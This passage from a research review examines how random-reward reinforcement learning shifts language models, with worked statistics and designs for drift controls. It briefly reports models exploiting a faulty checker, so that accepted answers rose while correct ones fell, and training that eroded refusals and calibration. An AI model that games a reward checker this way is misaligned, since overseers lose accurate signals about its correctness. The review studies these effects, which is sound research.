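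These models differ in maximum response length as well as strength. Chen and colleagues allowed R1-Distill-Llama-8B and QwQ-32B up to 8,192 tokens per response, whereas Qwen2.5-Math-7B can handle only about 4,000. Models that write long solutions might gain accuracy by finishing more of them within the limit. Comparing several checkpoints of one model would avoid some of these differences. However, nearby OLMo checkpoints changed in opposite directions under random rewards, so starting accuracy is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

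### Why the clipping experiments may disagree

Chen and colleagues say they matched all of Shao and colleagues' settings except the prompt. Their prompt told the model to put its final answer in a box, and they say Shao and colleagues' prompt did not. But the 2025 version of *Spurious Rewards* says its system prompt for Qwen2.5-Math did include this instruction, so it is unclear how the prompts differed. Even a small difference could matter, because this model's accuracy is very sensitive to the prompt.

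Chance is another possible explanation. Some of Chen and colleagues' runs improved and others got worse under the same settings. With this much variation, comparing a few runs with clipping to a few without could suggest either that clipping matters or that it doesn't.

Besides introducing a bias, clipping limits how far repeated updates from one batch can move the model, which helps keep training stable. When Chen and colleagues trained R1-Distill-Llama-8B without clipping, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, but at around step 150 the gradients exploded and accuracy fell sharply. Whether removing clipping appears to help or hurt therefore probably depends on when the run is stopped.

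A poor result without clipping may therefore come from instability rather than the loss of a helpful bias. Making only one update per batch would be a cleaner test, because every ratio would equal 1 when the update was computed and clipping would have no effect. The total number of updates would have to stay the same for a fair comparison.

Oertell and colleagues' experiments are even harder to compare. Chen and colleagues note that Oertell and colleagues used different training problems, limited responses to 1,024 tokens instead of 4,096, halved the batch size, and used a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁷ instead of 5 × 10⁻⁷. The lower learning rate makes a flat result more likely in a run of fixed length, because a random walk with steps one-fifth as large needs 25 times as many to cover the same distance. Even so, their GRPO runs changed considerably. The smaller batches have the opposite effect,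 because each update averages over fewer random rewards and is therefore noisier.

### Which mechanisms produce systematic drift?

Some of these mechanisms contribute to the systematic part of drift, m, and others to the random part, eₛ.

| Mechanism | Part of drift | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|
| Chance associations between rewards and features of responses | Random (eₛ) | Direction differs from run to run |
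| Reward misalignment | Random (eₛ) | Affects how widely runs vary |
| Upper clip | Systematic (m) | Holds back rare tokens and lowers entropy |
| Lower clip | Systematic (m) | Protects rare tokens and raises entropy |
| Unequal effect of equal steps in log-odds | Systematic (m) | Moves a two-way choice towards one half; raises entropy if the choice is already lopsided |

The evidence is strongest for chance and for the effects of the two clips on entropy. Changing the seed can reverse the result of a run, and theory and experiment agree on how the clips affect entropy. The evidence for the effect of equal log-odds steps comes from a simplified model, although the rise in entropy without clipping is consistent with that effect. The cause of the unclipped Llama model's collapse is less clear. Random updates may have triggered it, but an exploding gradient would probably damage accuracy in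 any run where it happened.

A systematic effect on tokens may not change accuracy in a consistent direction. For example, the upper clip could make two models more committed to their usual answers, which could help one and harm the other. The direction of the effect also depends on which tokens are common at the start of training, so the average drift can differ between models even if the mechanism is the same.

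Qwen2.5-Math-7B's shift to Python is consistent with systematic drift caused by the upper clip, because code was already its more common choice. But a random walk could also have raised code use from 65% to more than 90% in a single run. If the upper clip is the cause, code use should rise in most repeated runs with clipping, and less often when each batch gets only one update.

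## Does random-reward training also damage behaviours outside the training task?

Most random-reward experiments train and test a model on mathematics. Random rewards lowered the scores of some Llama and OLMo models, but those scores measured the skill being trained. The multitask explanation concerns behaviours outside the training task, such as following instructions or declining to answer unanswerable questions.

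No published study appears to measure refusals, calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy), factual accuracy or general knowledge after both random-reward and true-reward training. Researchers who include an uninformative reward mostly use it to explain gains on the trained task. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) compares its own reward with a random reward and with an answer key to show that its reward caused the improvement. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) tests whether its trained agents forget general skills. It also trains a control on a format-only reward, but uses that control to explain the task gain. Mao and colleagues ran both random and true rewards with several seeds and scored each run on its training task.

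For instruction following, there is one partial exception.

### A Greek reasoning model under true and random rewards

In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) started with a version of Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B that they had trained to reason in Greek when asked a question in Greek. This starting model left out the requested answer line on 24.1% of questions. When a Greek question included an instruction to reason in English, the model followed it only 44.8% of the time.

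They then trained this model with GRPO under four rewards, using the same 2,000 prompts, data order, number of steps and seed each time. The first reward was a random number. The second gave credit for correct answers, for including the answer line and for finishing within the token limit. The third added credit for reasoning in the right language, and the fourth also gave credit for obeying instructions about language. None of the runs had a KL penalty.

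| Training reward | Reasons in Greek on Greek questions | Leaves out the answer line | Obeys "reason in English" | Obeys "reason in Greek" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 97.98% | 24.1% | 44.8% | 83.7% |
| Random | 98.06% | 22.1% | 44.1% | 83.8% |
| Correctness, answer line, finishing | 98.22% | 2.5% | 48.8% | 84.7% |
| The same plus language | 98.02% | 5.6% | 45.9% | 84.5% |
| The same plus language and obedience | 98.27% | 2.8% | 53.9% | 85.7% |

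The third row is the most useful for comparing unrewarded behaviour because its reward did not depend on language. The model kept reasoning in Greek, and it obeyed the instruction to reason in English slightly more often. The 4.7-point gap from the random run is about twice its standard error on 1,000 questions, without accounting for differences between seeds.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos had expected a reward for accuracy to erode the Greek reasoning, because earlier work on smaller models had found that such rewards destroyed language consistency, but it did not. Their experiment is therefore evidence that a short random-reward run can leave unrewarded behaviour almost unchanged. It cannot show whether degradation comes from drift or trade-off, because the informative reward did not cause any.

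The training was also light. The model wrote 16,000 responses per run, about one-nineteenth as many as in Shao and colleagues' 300-step runs, so random drift had less chance to build up. The researchers trained it with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed.

The experiment used only one run per reward, although the researchers' earlier results suggest that seeds matter. When they repeated a supervised training run on the same base model with three seeds, the models left out the answer line on 10%, 41% and 3% of questions. In the random-reward run, the share of questions with no answer line fell by two percentage points, which is about 2.4 standard errors on 5,156 questions, though the researchers describe the run as flat. More runs would be needed to tell whether that small change is systematic.

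### Copies that could not control their rewards

*Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (Schulz, 2026) used *yoked* rewards, which are copied in order from another run and so do not depend on what the receiving model writes. The design comes from experiments on learned helplessness, in which one dog could end electric shocks by pressing a panel and its partner got the same shocks whatever it did.

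The first experiment had three stages.

1. Schulz taught Qwen3-0.6B to answer "B, then A" in a two-turn button game and "A, then B" in a second game.
2. Pairs of identical copies played the first game for 64 updates, with eight plays per update. One copy had control: it earned a reward with probability 0.9 after "B, then A" and 0.1 after any other answer. Its yoked twin received the same rewards whatever it answered. Every copy also had supervised practice on the second game.
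3. Schulz kept only the copies' weights and trained each copy on a new version of the game with different answer tokens, to see how quickly it learned.

On a scale of expected reward minus costs, the copies with control improved by 4.02 points more than their twins and were ahead in all eight pairs. The advantage was 3.90 points in four pairs of the larger Qwen3-1.7B.

Schulz added reference copies that had only the supervised practice, to test whether control had helped later learning or the lack of it had done harm. The copies with control gained 3.81 points more than the reference copies. The yoked copies gained 0.56 points more, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.22 to 1.50, so uninformative rewards did little or no harm to later learning. Copies trained to imitate the rewarded answers, without rewards, gained 3.35 points more than the reference copies, so much of the benefit of control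 came from practising those answers.

These results measure how fast a model learns something new. Schulz did not test the copies on general knowledge, instruction following or any other ability they had before the experiment. The second game cannot measure forgetting either, because every copy kept practising it. The finding that lacking control did little harm is therefore not direct evidence about retained abilities.

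The yoked copies mostly abandoned the answer they had learned for the first game. They gave "B, then A" in only 634 of 4,096 plays, against 4,039 for the copies with control, and gave "A, then A" in 2,369. The game subtracted 0.2 from the reward for starting with B, which can explain this change without drift. For a copy with control, "B, then A" was still worth 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 on average, compared with 0.1 for "A, then A". The rest of a yoked copy's reward did not depend on its answer, so starting with A was always better by 0.2. Evidently, a small penalty tied to a model's answer can steer the model when the rest of its reward is unrelated to what it does.

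A second experiment removed the penalty and trained both copies in each pair on the same prewritten answers, with two rewards in every eight plays. One copy received its rewards for one particular answer, and the other received them on randomly chosen plays. The copy rewarded for the particular answer then learned a new three-step task faster in all 16 pairs, by 8.67 points on average. This experiment had no reference copies, so the gap could reflect a benefit from informative rewards, harm from random ones, or both.

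*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) also compares an informative reward with a random one, in training a model to give honest verdicts. The informative reward checked the model's supporting evidence, and the random reward had the same average value. Runs that began slightly below the paper's threshold for becoming honest could still become honest with the evidence check, but none did with the random reward. The experiment tests whether checking a rewarded behaviour helps, so it doesn't show what random rewards do to an unrewarded one.

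### Refusals when only correct answers earn a reward

The clearest evidence of damage comes from training with informative rewards. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) wrote mathematics problems that lack the information needed to solve them. Standard reinforcement fine-tuning could reduce models' refusal rates by more than 80%. Making unanswerable problems 10% of the training set largely restored refusals, with little loss of accuracy on solvable problems.

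Their main comparison is between models before and after ordinary training, with no random-reward run, so it doesn't show what caused the fall. But the reward in ordinary training can affect refusal, so refusal is not quite an unrewarded behaviour. Suppose a model attempts a solvable problem 16 times and gives six correct answers, six wrong answers and four refusals. The correct answers each get an advantage of about +1.29, and the wrong answers and refusals each get about −0.77. Training therefore makes refusing less likely on solvable problems, and the model may carry this over to problems with no solution.

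That would be interference. A coin toss would reward refusals as often as answers, so on this account it should not consistently reduce them.

In *KnowRL* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model refused more and gave fewer wrong answers when refusals earned a positive reward. When refusals earned a penalty instead, wrong answers increased significantly. This shows that a reward can control refusals, but it does not rule out drift, because a reward could also correct a decline that began as drift.

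*The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) warns that a model which attempts more questions can look less knowledgeable than it is. For example, a model might answer 40 of 100 questions correctly, get 10 wrong and decline 50. If it later guesses at those 50 and gets five right, its wrong answers rise from 10 to 55 even though it has forgotten nothing. The paper therefore compares accuracy on questions that both models attempted. Tests for lost knowledge after random-reward training would need the same precaution.

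### Confidence that rises with training

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on DeepScaleR, the problem set that Shao and colleagues used, and measured its confidence on AIME 2024 questions. Average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001 (a standard deviation of about 0.08 before training and 0.03 after). This left less room to distinguish, by confidence, answers that were likely to be right from those that were not.

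The paper reports that calibration got worse, with the model becoming too confident even in wrong answers. A rise in confidence alone would not show this, because the gap between confidence and accuracy would stay the same if accuracy also rose by ten points.

*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) points out that the usual reward depends only on correctness, so it does nothing to lower a model's confidence in a wrong answer. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) also found that GRPO left models overconfident, while supervised fine-tuning gave much better calibration. It argues that nearly all the reasoning a model samples already ends in a high probability for the final decision. GRPO can reinforce only what the model samples, so it has few well-calibrated examples to reinforce. This explains why overconfidence persists, but not why confidence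 rose during training.

Drift is a plausible explanation for some of that rise, since policy entropy fell under random rewards in Park and colleagues' experiments with ordinary clipping. If a model's confidence is measured by the probabilities it gives its own answers, lower entropy can raise it without improving accuracy. For example, a model might give its preferred answer a probability of 0.7 before training and 0.9 afterwards, even though that answer is right just as often as before.

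An informative reward could also raise confidence by repeatedly reinforcing answers that are usually correct. Neither GRPO comparison includes a random-reward run, which would show how much of the rise depends on the reward being informative. Such a run may be most useful for calibration, of the behaviours considered here, because a mechanism for systematic drift is already known.

### Rising rewards and falling quality

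Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained models on open-ended medical and scientific questions. During training, the language model GPT-4o mini scored each response against a rubric, a list of criteria such as clear language and good organisation. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the models' responses on a separate benchmark.

For Qwen3-8B on medical questions, the training judge's and the stronger judge's scores both rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240, then fell to about 28% by step 600, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5% to about 46%. A constant bias in either judge could not make one score fall as the other rose, but the stronger judge might have made different errors as the responses changed.

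Yang and colleagues compared different rubric rewards but report no random-reward run, so their results cannot rule out that long training damages responses to some extent whatever the reward. Their proposed remedy, randomly leaving out some criteria at each step, provides a partial check. The science score fell 21.5 points from its peak when all criteria were used, but 16.4 points when about half were left out. Leaving out criteria made the reward noisier, yet the score fell less, so noise alone is unlikely to have caused the extra 5.1-point decline. The comparison cannot explain the other 16.4 points.

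*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) reports a more extreme decline with a faulty automatic checker. Over 20 rounds of GRPO, the share of answers the checker accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that was correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. Acceptance rose and correctness fell in all five seeds, so purely random drift is a poor explanation.

This fall in accuracy is surprising if every accepted answer earns the same reward, because the reward would then favour accepted answers over rejected ones, but not accepted wrong answers over correct ones. Increasing the probability of all accepted answers by the same factor would have raised accuracy to 30.5/69.5, or about 44%. Accepted wrong answers may have had an advantage because they were already more common than correct ones, so GRPO would sample and reinforce them more often. A coin-toss run from the same starting model could show whether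 the model also moves towards wrong answers without the checker.

### Cases where other abilities survived or recovered

Informative rewards do not always harm other abilities. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) trained three models by reinforcement learning to predict their own behaviour and tested them on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. The score rose by 2.6 percentage points in Llama-3.1-8B and fell by 4.6 in Qwen3-8B and 5.1 in GPT-OSS-20B. These before-and-after comparisons cannot separate the effect of the reward from drift, which could raise or lower scores.

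*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared GRPO with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example responses. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools. They tested the trained models on six other benchmarks, including IFEval for instruction following, MMLU for general knowledge and TruthfulQA for common misconceptions.

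With GRPO, performance on the earlier abilities stayed nearly unchanged as the model improved at the new task, while supervised fine-tuning caused substantial forgetting for similar improvements. GRPO had no KL penalty, so an explicit penalty cannot explain the difference. The researchers trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved, so their results are good evidence that reinforcement learning can preserve earlier abilities, but weaker evidence that a typical run will.

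Reinforcement learning can also restore some of what earlier training removed. In *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025) used supervised learning to fine-tune Qwen2.5-7B on reasoning examples, then trained it on mathematics with DAPO, a variant of GRPO.

| Benchmark | Best checkpoint during supervised fine-tuning | End of supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
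|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 74.50 | 70.10 | 72.90 |
| TruthfulQA | 66.96 | 59.50 | 65.20 |
| IFEval | 61.37 | 52.13 | 52.31 |
| MMLU-Pro | 67.14 | 65.71 | 71.43 |
| Average of six benchmarks | 55.26 | 51.11 | 54.64 |

The "best checkpoint" is the one with the best average on these benchmarks. The average recovered most of its loss, but instruction following did not. IFEval has 541 prompts, so the gain of 0.18 points is one extra prompt. The MMLU-Pro scores are all multiples of 1/70, which suggests that its gain came from only about four questions. TruthfulQA gives better evidence of recovery, although the smaller Qwen2.5-3B regained only 3.5 of the 10.5 points it had lost on it.

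A random-reward comparison is as necessary for these recoveries as for the losses, because any further training might weaken habits that supervised fine-tuning introduced. In a separate experiment with a Llama model and a card game, Jin and colleagues found that reinforcement learning restored lost ability only from checkpoints that already solved roughly 40% to 80% of the training problems. They attribute this to a suitable balance of positive and negative rewards at those checkpoints. Rewards assigned by coin toss would have that balance at every checkpoint, so if balance alone were enough, random rewards should restore lost ability from all of them.

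### Does distance from the original model predict forgetting?

Shenfeld and colleagues propose that forgetting depends on how far training moves a model from its original behaviour on the new task. Their measure is the average, over the new task's prompts, of

KL(original model ‖ trained model).

The researchers first tested this in a small neural network that had learned to classify images of digits and clothing. They trained it further to distinguish even digits from odd ones, then measured how much it forgot about clothing. A quadratic function of KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 34% for the total size of the weight changes. In the language models, KL divergence explained 71%.

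They also showed that two training methods could follow the same curve. When they chose the supervised examples to minimise KL divergence, the small network forgot less than it did with reinforcement learning. This suggests that KL divergence matters more than the training method, but they do not establish why a larger divergence causes more forgetting. Interference and limited capacity are among the explanations they consider.

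*Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker relationship between KL divergence and forgetting. GRPO again produced less of both than supervised fine-tuning, but their correlation was only 0.52, so a straight line would explain about 27% of the variation. The study estimated KL divergence from 100 examples and combined results across models, methods and datasets, which may have made the relationship look weaker. In some cases, a larger divergence did not bring more forgetting.

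Staying close to the original model can limit reward, even without a penalty for effort. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) proves, under its assumptions, that for any limit on how far a model departs from human language, some looser limit permits a higher expected reward. The theorem cannot apply to random rewards, because departing further does not increase the expected reward when rewards are random.

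Shenfeld and colleagues' theory also gives no reason to expect a model to change under random rewards. In their simplified account, reinforcement learning keeps the responses that earn a reward and discards the rest. When rewards are random, the responses it keeps have, on average, the same distribution as the originals. Real training still changes the model through chance updates and clipping effects, which this account omits.

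That movement can be as large as the movement under a true reward, at least for a single behaviour. If the share of answers with code changes from p to q, the KL divergence for that choice is

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

For Qwen2.5-Math-7B in Shao and colleagues' experiments, the change from 65.0% to 82.0% under random rewards is a divergence of about 0.082, and the change to 47.4% under true rewards is about 0.063. These are lower bounds on the divergence between whole responses, so they don't show which run moved further overall.

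If forgetting depends only on distance, a random-reward run that moves as far as a true-reward run should forget about as much. Shenfeld and colleagues' main experiments include no random-reward run, so we don't know whether random-reward models would fall on the same curve.

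## How can a random-reward run separate drift from the effect of the reward?

Most of the studies that found damage outside the training task did not include a random-reward run, so they cannot show how much of the damage was drift. With such a run, the effect of the reward can be estimated by subtracting the damage under random reward from the damage under the real reward. This works only if the two kinds of training differ in nothing but the information in the reward and the effect of the reward simply adds to drift, and neither condition is guaranteed.

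### Three arms and two subtractions

The comparison has three arms: an untrained model, random-reward training and true-reward training. It works as follows.

1. Test the original model on the unrewarded behaviour, such as following instructions.
2. Train several copies of that model on coin-toss rewards, with a different seed for each copy.
3. Train several more copies on the true reward, using the same prompts, number of steps and settings.
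4. Test every trained copy on the same questions, after a number of steps chosen in advance.

Two subtractions then divide up the total change:

drift = random-reward average − untrained score

reward-dependent part = true-reward average − random-reward average.

Here is a hypothetical example with scores out of 100 for instruction following.

| Arm | Runs | Average score | Standard deviation between runs |
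|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | n/a | 80 | n/a |
| Random reward | 5 | 76 | 3 |
| True reward | 5 | 68 | 2 |

Drift is 76 − 80 = −4, and the reward-dependent part is 68 − 76 = −8. The standard error of the reward-dependent part is

√(3²/5 + 2²/5) ≈ 1.6.

With only five runs per arm, the 95% confidence interval is about −11.8 to −4.2 for the reward-dependent part and about −7.7 to −0.3 for drift. The reward clearly has an effect in this example, and there is probably some drift too, but its size is uncertain.

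The two estimates also depend on each other, because both use the random-reward average. If further runs raised that average from 76 to 78, the estimated drift would shrink to −2 and the estimated reward-dependent part would grow to −10, but the total would still be −12.

Small differences in settings can spoil the comparison. Mao and colleagues trained OLMo checkpoints on both true and random rewards, but only the random-reward runs had an extra loss term, with a coefficient of 0.01. The gap between the two sets of runs therefore reflects that term as well as the reward.

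The random-reward and true-reward runs also have to use the same prompts, because *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* found that the effect of random rewards depends on the prompts. We can't measure drift on one set of prompts and subtract it from the change during true-reward training on another.

If the recipe includes other training signals, such as supervised practice on example answers, the baseline should be a model that had the practice but no reward, not the untrained model. Schulz used reference copies of this kind.

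### Why averages are not enough

Random drift can be large in individual runs but mostly cancel out in the average. One of Mao and colleagues' OLMo 2 checkpoints, 38 billion tokens into mid-training, scored 21.0% on arithmetic. After random-reward training, eight runs from that checkpoint scored 0%, 1%, 8%, 13.5%, 14%, 21.5%, 40% and 82%. Their average of 22.5% suggests a systematic drift of only +1.5 points, which alone would make random rewards look almost harmless, but their standard deviation is 27 points.

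The average is also uncertain, with a standard error of nearly 10 points, so these runs are compatible with a substantial systematic drift in either direction.

The spread between runs limits what a single true-reward run can show. In the hypothetical example, a 95% prediction interval for one more random-reward run is

76 ± 2.78 × 3 × √(1 + 1/5),

or about 67 to 85. A single true-reward run that scored 68 would fall inside this range, so it could not be distinguished from drift, even though the averages of five runs differ clearly.

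Placebo runs vary in other kinds of training too. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) trained language-model agents with an added prediction loss, and shuffled the prediction targets in its placebo runs. Two placebo runs with different seeds scored 81.4% and 67.9% on 140 test tasks. With only one placebo run, the conclusion about how much the real targets helped could have depended on the seed.

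Testing each model on more questions doesn't solve this problem, because it measures the same few runs more precisely but doesn't show how other runs would turn out. Mao and colleagues therefore count each training seed, not each test question, as one observation. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) checks its comparisons by resampling seeds and test problems together to account for random variation in both.

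A few noisy runs will often miss a real difference, so a claim that there is no drift needs its own test. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* treats two methods as equivalent only if the data rule out a difference larger than a set margin, usually two percentage points. If the standard deviation between random-reward runs is 3 points, it would take at least nine runs to show that systematic drift is within two points of zero, even if the average change were exactly zero.

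### When a coin toss pushes harder than a true reward

The two trained arms can differ in the size of their updates as well as in the information they receive. GRPO learns nothing from a group of responses that all earn the same reward. With a fair coin and 16 responses per prompt, the chance of such a group is

2 × 0.5¹⁶ ≈ 0.00003,

or about 3 in 100,000. Under a true reward, a model that is right 90% of the time gets all 16 responses right with probability

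0.9¹⁶ ≈ 0.19,

so about 19% of its groups produce no update. The mismatch is larger for more accurate models and smaller groups.

| Responses per group | No update: fair coin | No update: true reward, 90% accuracy | No update: true reward, 99% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12.5% | 65.6% | 96.1% |
| 8 | 0.8% | 43.0% | 92.3% |
| 16 | 0.003% | 18.5% | 85.1% |

Mao and colleagues used groups of four responses, and many of their true-reward runs ended with a test accuracy of 99% or more. If the responses sampled in training were equally accurate, nearly all groups late in those runs would have produced no update. In the random-reward runs, about 87.5% of groups still produced an update.

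This matters because drift depends on the size of the updates. Mao and colleagues show that even when the average gradient is zero, a smooth measure of behaviour can change on average after a small step η by about

(η²/2) × tr(H × C).

H describes how the measure curves as the parameters change, C is the covariance of the gradients, and tr adds up the diagonal entries of the product. If fewer groups produce an update and nothing else changes, C and this kind of drift both shrink in proportion.

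Suppose all of the −4 drift in the hypothetical example came from this effect. If the true-reward model were 90% accurate throughout training, it would drift by only about 0.81 × −4 = −3.3, and the reward-dependent part would be −8.7 instead of −8. At 99% accuracy, the drift would be about −0.6 and the reward-dependent part −11.4. Plain subtraction would understate the effect of the reward in both cases.

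Real corrections would be harder to calculate, because the AdamW optimiser's rescaling of gradients may partly make up for the missing groups, and drift from clipping need not shrink in the same proportion.

The random-reward run can get larger updates at each step than the true-reward run and still end up closer to the original model. This is because updates from a true reward tend to point in similar directions, while those from a random reward largely cancel out.

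### Matching the two trained arms

The rate of random reward has to match the model's accuracy on each prompt separately. The simplest remedy, a biased coin that gives a reward as often as the model is right overall, matches only the average. Suppose a model always solves half of its training problems and solves the other half 80% of the time, so that its overall accuracy is 90%. With groups of 16, about 51% of groups would produce no update under the true reward, compared with 19% under a coin that gives a reward 90% of the time.

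Shuffling the rewards within each group can separate drift from the effect of the reward. The checker scores the group's 16 responses as usual, and the software then reassigns the 16 rewards among them at random. If 12 responses are correct, 12 still get a reward, but correct responses are no more likely to get one than wrong responses. As in normal training, a group whose rewards are all equal produces no update.

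Shuffled rewards still carry some information about correctness, because the answer key determines which prompts produce updates and how large those updates are. Mao and colleagues prove that when each reward is an independent coin toss, replacing the checker with any other would not change the distribution of training runs, but this guarantee does not hold for shuffled rewards.

The shuffled arm also stops matching the true-reward arm once their accuracies differ. If true-reward training raises accuracy to 90% while the shuffled arm stays at 50%, the shuffled arm will still get an update from nearly every group.

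**Yoked rewards** avoid this by copying the number of rewards each prompt receives in a true-reward run. If 15 of that run's 16 responses to a prompt earn a reward, then 15 of the random-reward run's responses to the same prompt at the same step also get one. The two runs then have the same number of groups without an update throughout training.

The psychologist Russell Church objected to yoking in animal experiments in 1964. As Schulz explains it, a shock ends when the animal with control responds, so the timing suits that animal better than its yoked partner, and testing more pairs does not remove the bias. Copies of a language model avoid the problem of individual differences because they start out identical, and any later differences due to chance do not consistently favour either copy.

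If identical copies also share a sampling seed, they will write the same responses to the first prompt, so the copied rewards will be correct for the partner's answers. The copies therefore need different sampling seeds, or the experimenter must shuffle each set of copied rewards.

A yoked run's rewards are also random in a different way from a fair coin's. When 15 of 16 responses earn a reward, the remaining response gets an advantage of about −3.87 and the others get about +0.26. The large penalty falls on a wrong answer in the true-reward run, but on an arbitrary one in the yoked run, usually a correct one if the model is accurate. Late in training, the yoked model therefore gets occasional strong pushes against arbitrary responses, whereas a fair coin would give it many moderate pushes in both directions. The yoked run is the better control for a particular true-reward run, but it doesn't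 measure the drift that a fair coin would cause.

Yoking also doesn't match the responses, since the two models gradually start to write different things. Schulz's second experiment removed this difference by using prewritten answers, which isolates the link between answers and rewards. But in ordinary training, the reward changes what the model writes, and the model then trains on those new responses. If this feedback causes much of the change in an unrewarded behaviour, training on fixed answers will understate the effect of the reward.

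**Matching on KL divergence** compares models that have moved equally far from the original model's behaviour, even if they took different numbers of steps. Suppose the random-reward model in the hypothetical example has a KL divergence of 0.04 after 300 steps and the true-reward model has 0.10. If the true-reward model had scored 74 when its divergence was 0.04, the gap at equal distance would be 74 − 76 = −2 instead of −8.

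The smaller figure may leave out part of the effect that the experiment set out to measure, because the reward may have caused the model to move to a distance of 0.10, and matching on distance removes that contribution. If forgetting depended only on distance, as Shenfeld and colleagues' account suggests, the matched gap would be zero even when true-reward training caused far more forgetting. KL matching is useful for testing whether the reward does more damage than the distance alone would explain.

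**Matching on update size** means adjusting the learning rate or rescaling the gradients so that both arms change their parameters by the same amount at each step. This removes the mismatch that arises when some groups produce no update, but the random-reward model may still end up closer to its starting point because random steps partly cancel. Larger steps also push more token probabilities past the clipping limits, so the adjustment could change the drift.

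The size of a weight change is also a poor measure of the change in behaviour. Schulz notes that some ways of rescaling a network's weights leave its outputs unchanged. When Mao and colleagues trained on random tokens, the weights changed slightly more in runs without the mathematics instruction, but arithmetic scores varied widely only in runs that included it.

Each remedy distorts something, so it is sensible to report the plain coin-toss comparison alongside a yoked or shuffled one. If the reward-dependent part is similar in both, the mismatch in update size probably matters little. If it differs greatly, a single figure for drift is inadequate.

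### When drift and the effect of the reward do not add up

Even with perfectly matched updates, the subtraction is valid only if a true-reward run contains the same drift as a random-reward run. A true reward could cancel some of that drift by discouraging habits that spread by chance and lower accuracy, whereas nothing opposes those habits under random rewards.

A true reward could also amplify drift. If chance or clipping makes a habit more common, and responses with that habit are more often correct, training on the true reward has more examples of the habit to reinforce.

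An experimenter can reveal such an interaction by changing a source of drift in both trained arms. For example, they could compare ordinary clipping with one update per batch, which leaves clipping inactive. Suppose the original model again scores 80 and the results are as follows.

| Training | Average after random reward | Average after true reward | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One update per batch | 80 | 69 | −11 |
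| Several updates per batch, with clipping | 76 | 68 | −8 |

In this hypothetical case, switching to several updates with clipping lowers the score by 4 points under random rewards but only 1 point under true rewards. Subtracting 4 points of drift from the true-reward result therefore overcorrects by 3 points. The reward appears to lower the score by 8 points, although the drop is 11 points when this source of drift is absent.

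Interactions take many runs to detect. If the standard deviations are 3 for random rewards and 2 for true rewards, as before, five runs in each of the four conditions give the 3-point interaction a standard error of about 2.3. Twelve runs in each would reduce this to about 1.5, which is barely enough to detect it.

Another design mixes true and random rewards. Schulz suggests reassigning rewards at random for a growing share of the prompts in a real training run, to test whether the model then learns later tasks more slowly. The same runs could track an unrewarded behaviour. In the first hypothetical example, if half the prompts had random rewards, a straight line between the scores of the two trained arms would predict 72. A score of 66 would mean that the mixture does more damage than either reward alone, which a fixed amount of drift could not explain. A smaller difference from 72 would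 be harder to interpret, because the effect of a true reward might level off before all the prompts have one.

### What the reward-dependent part contains

Replacing a random reward with a true one can cause both reallocation and interference. The −8 in the hypothetical example could therefore be all reallocation, all interference, or a mix, such as a loss of 10 points from reallocation and a gain of 2 from interference. More seeds would narrow the confidence interval around −8 but wouldn't show which explanation is right. Separating the two effects requires a different experiment, such as one that varies the supposedly scarce resource.

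### Fixing the predictions in advance

An experimenter who chooses the behaviour, the stopping point and the matching method after seeing the results could find support for almost any explanation. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026) gives an example of how to make such choices beforehand. The experiment did not use random rewards, but Allchin also had to determine whether a result came from the reward or from the training algorithm.

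Allchin trained small neural networks to steer a hidden machine that moves between a few states. In the parity task, for instance, the state is whether the sequence so far contains an even or an odd number of 1s. The network sees the sequence but not the state, and earns a reward only if the machine ends in the right state. To test whether a network had learned to track the state, Allchin trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to read the state from the network's internal activity.

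The probe did no better than chance with A2C, a weak training algorithm. Allchin wrote down two possible explanations before running PPO, a stronger one.

- **The optimiser is too weak.** Switching from A2C to PPO should then raise the probe's accuracy substantially, with the method of assigning credit held fixed.
- **A single reward at the end carries too little signal.** Changing how the algorithm spreads that reward over earlier actions should then raise the probe's accuracy, with the optimiser held fixed.

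Allchin tested all four combinations with five seeds each. For networks that could remember the whole sequence, the table shows how far the probe's accuracy exceeded that of always guessing the most common state.

| Optimiser | Credit for earlier actions | Parity (points) | Divisibility by 3 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | Full | 1 | 2 |
| A2C | Discounted | 2 | 15 |
| PPO | Full | 13 | 34 |
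| PPO | Discounted | 20 | 21 |

Allchin concluded that the optimiser mattered more, and gave up an earlier view that such a sparse reward could not teach a network the state. The parity results support this well. The divisibility results are less clear, because the switch to PPO added only 6 points with discounted credit. Discounting added 13 points under A2C and took away 13 under PPO. The confidence intervals are wide, but an interaction like this would make a simple subtraction misleading. The decision rule also required a "substantial" rise with no stated threshold, which left room for judgement after the results came in.

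A plan for a random-reward experiment could set a number. For example, it could treat changes of up to two points as too small to matter, and use 90% confidence intervals to decide between three outcomes:

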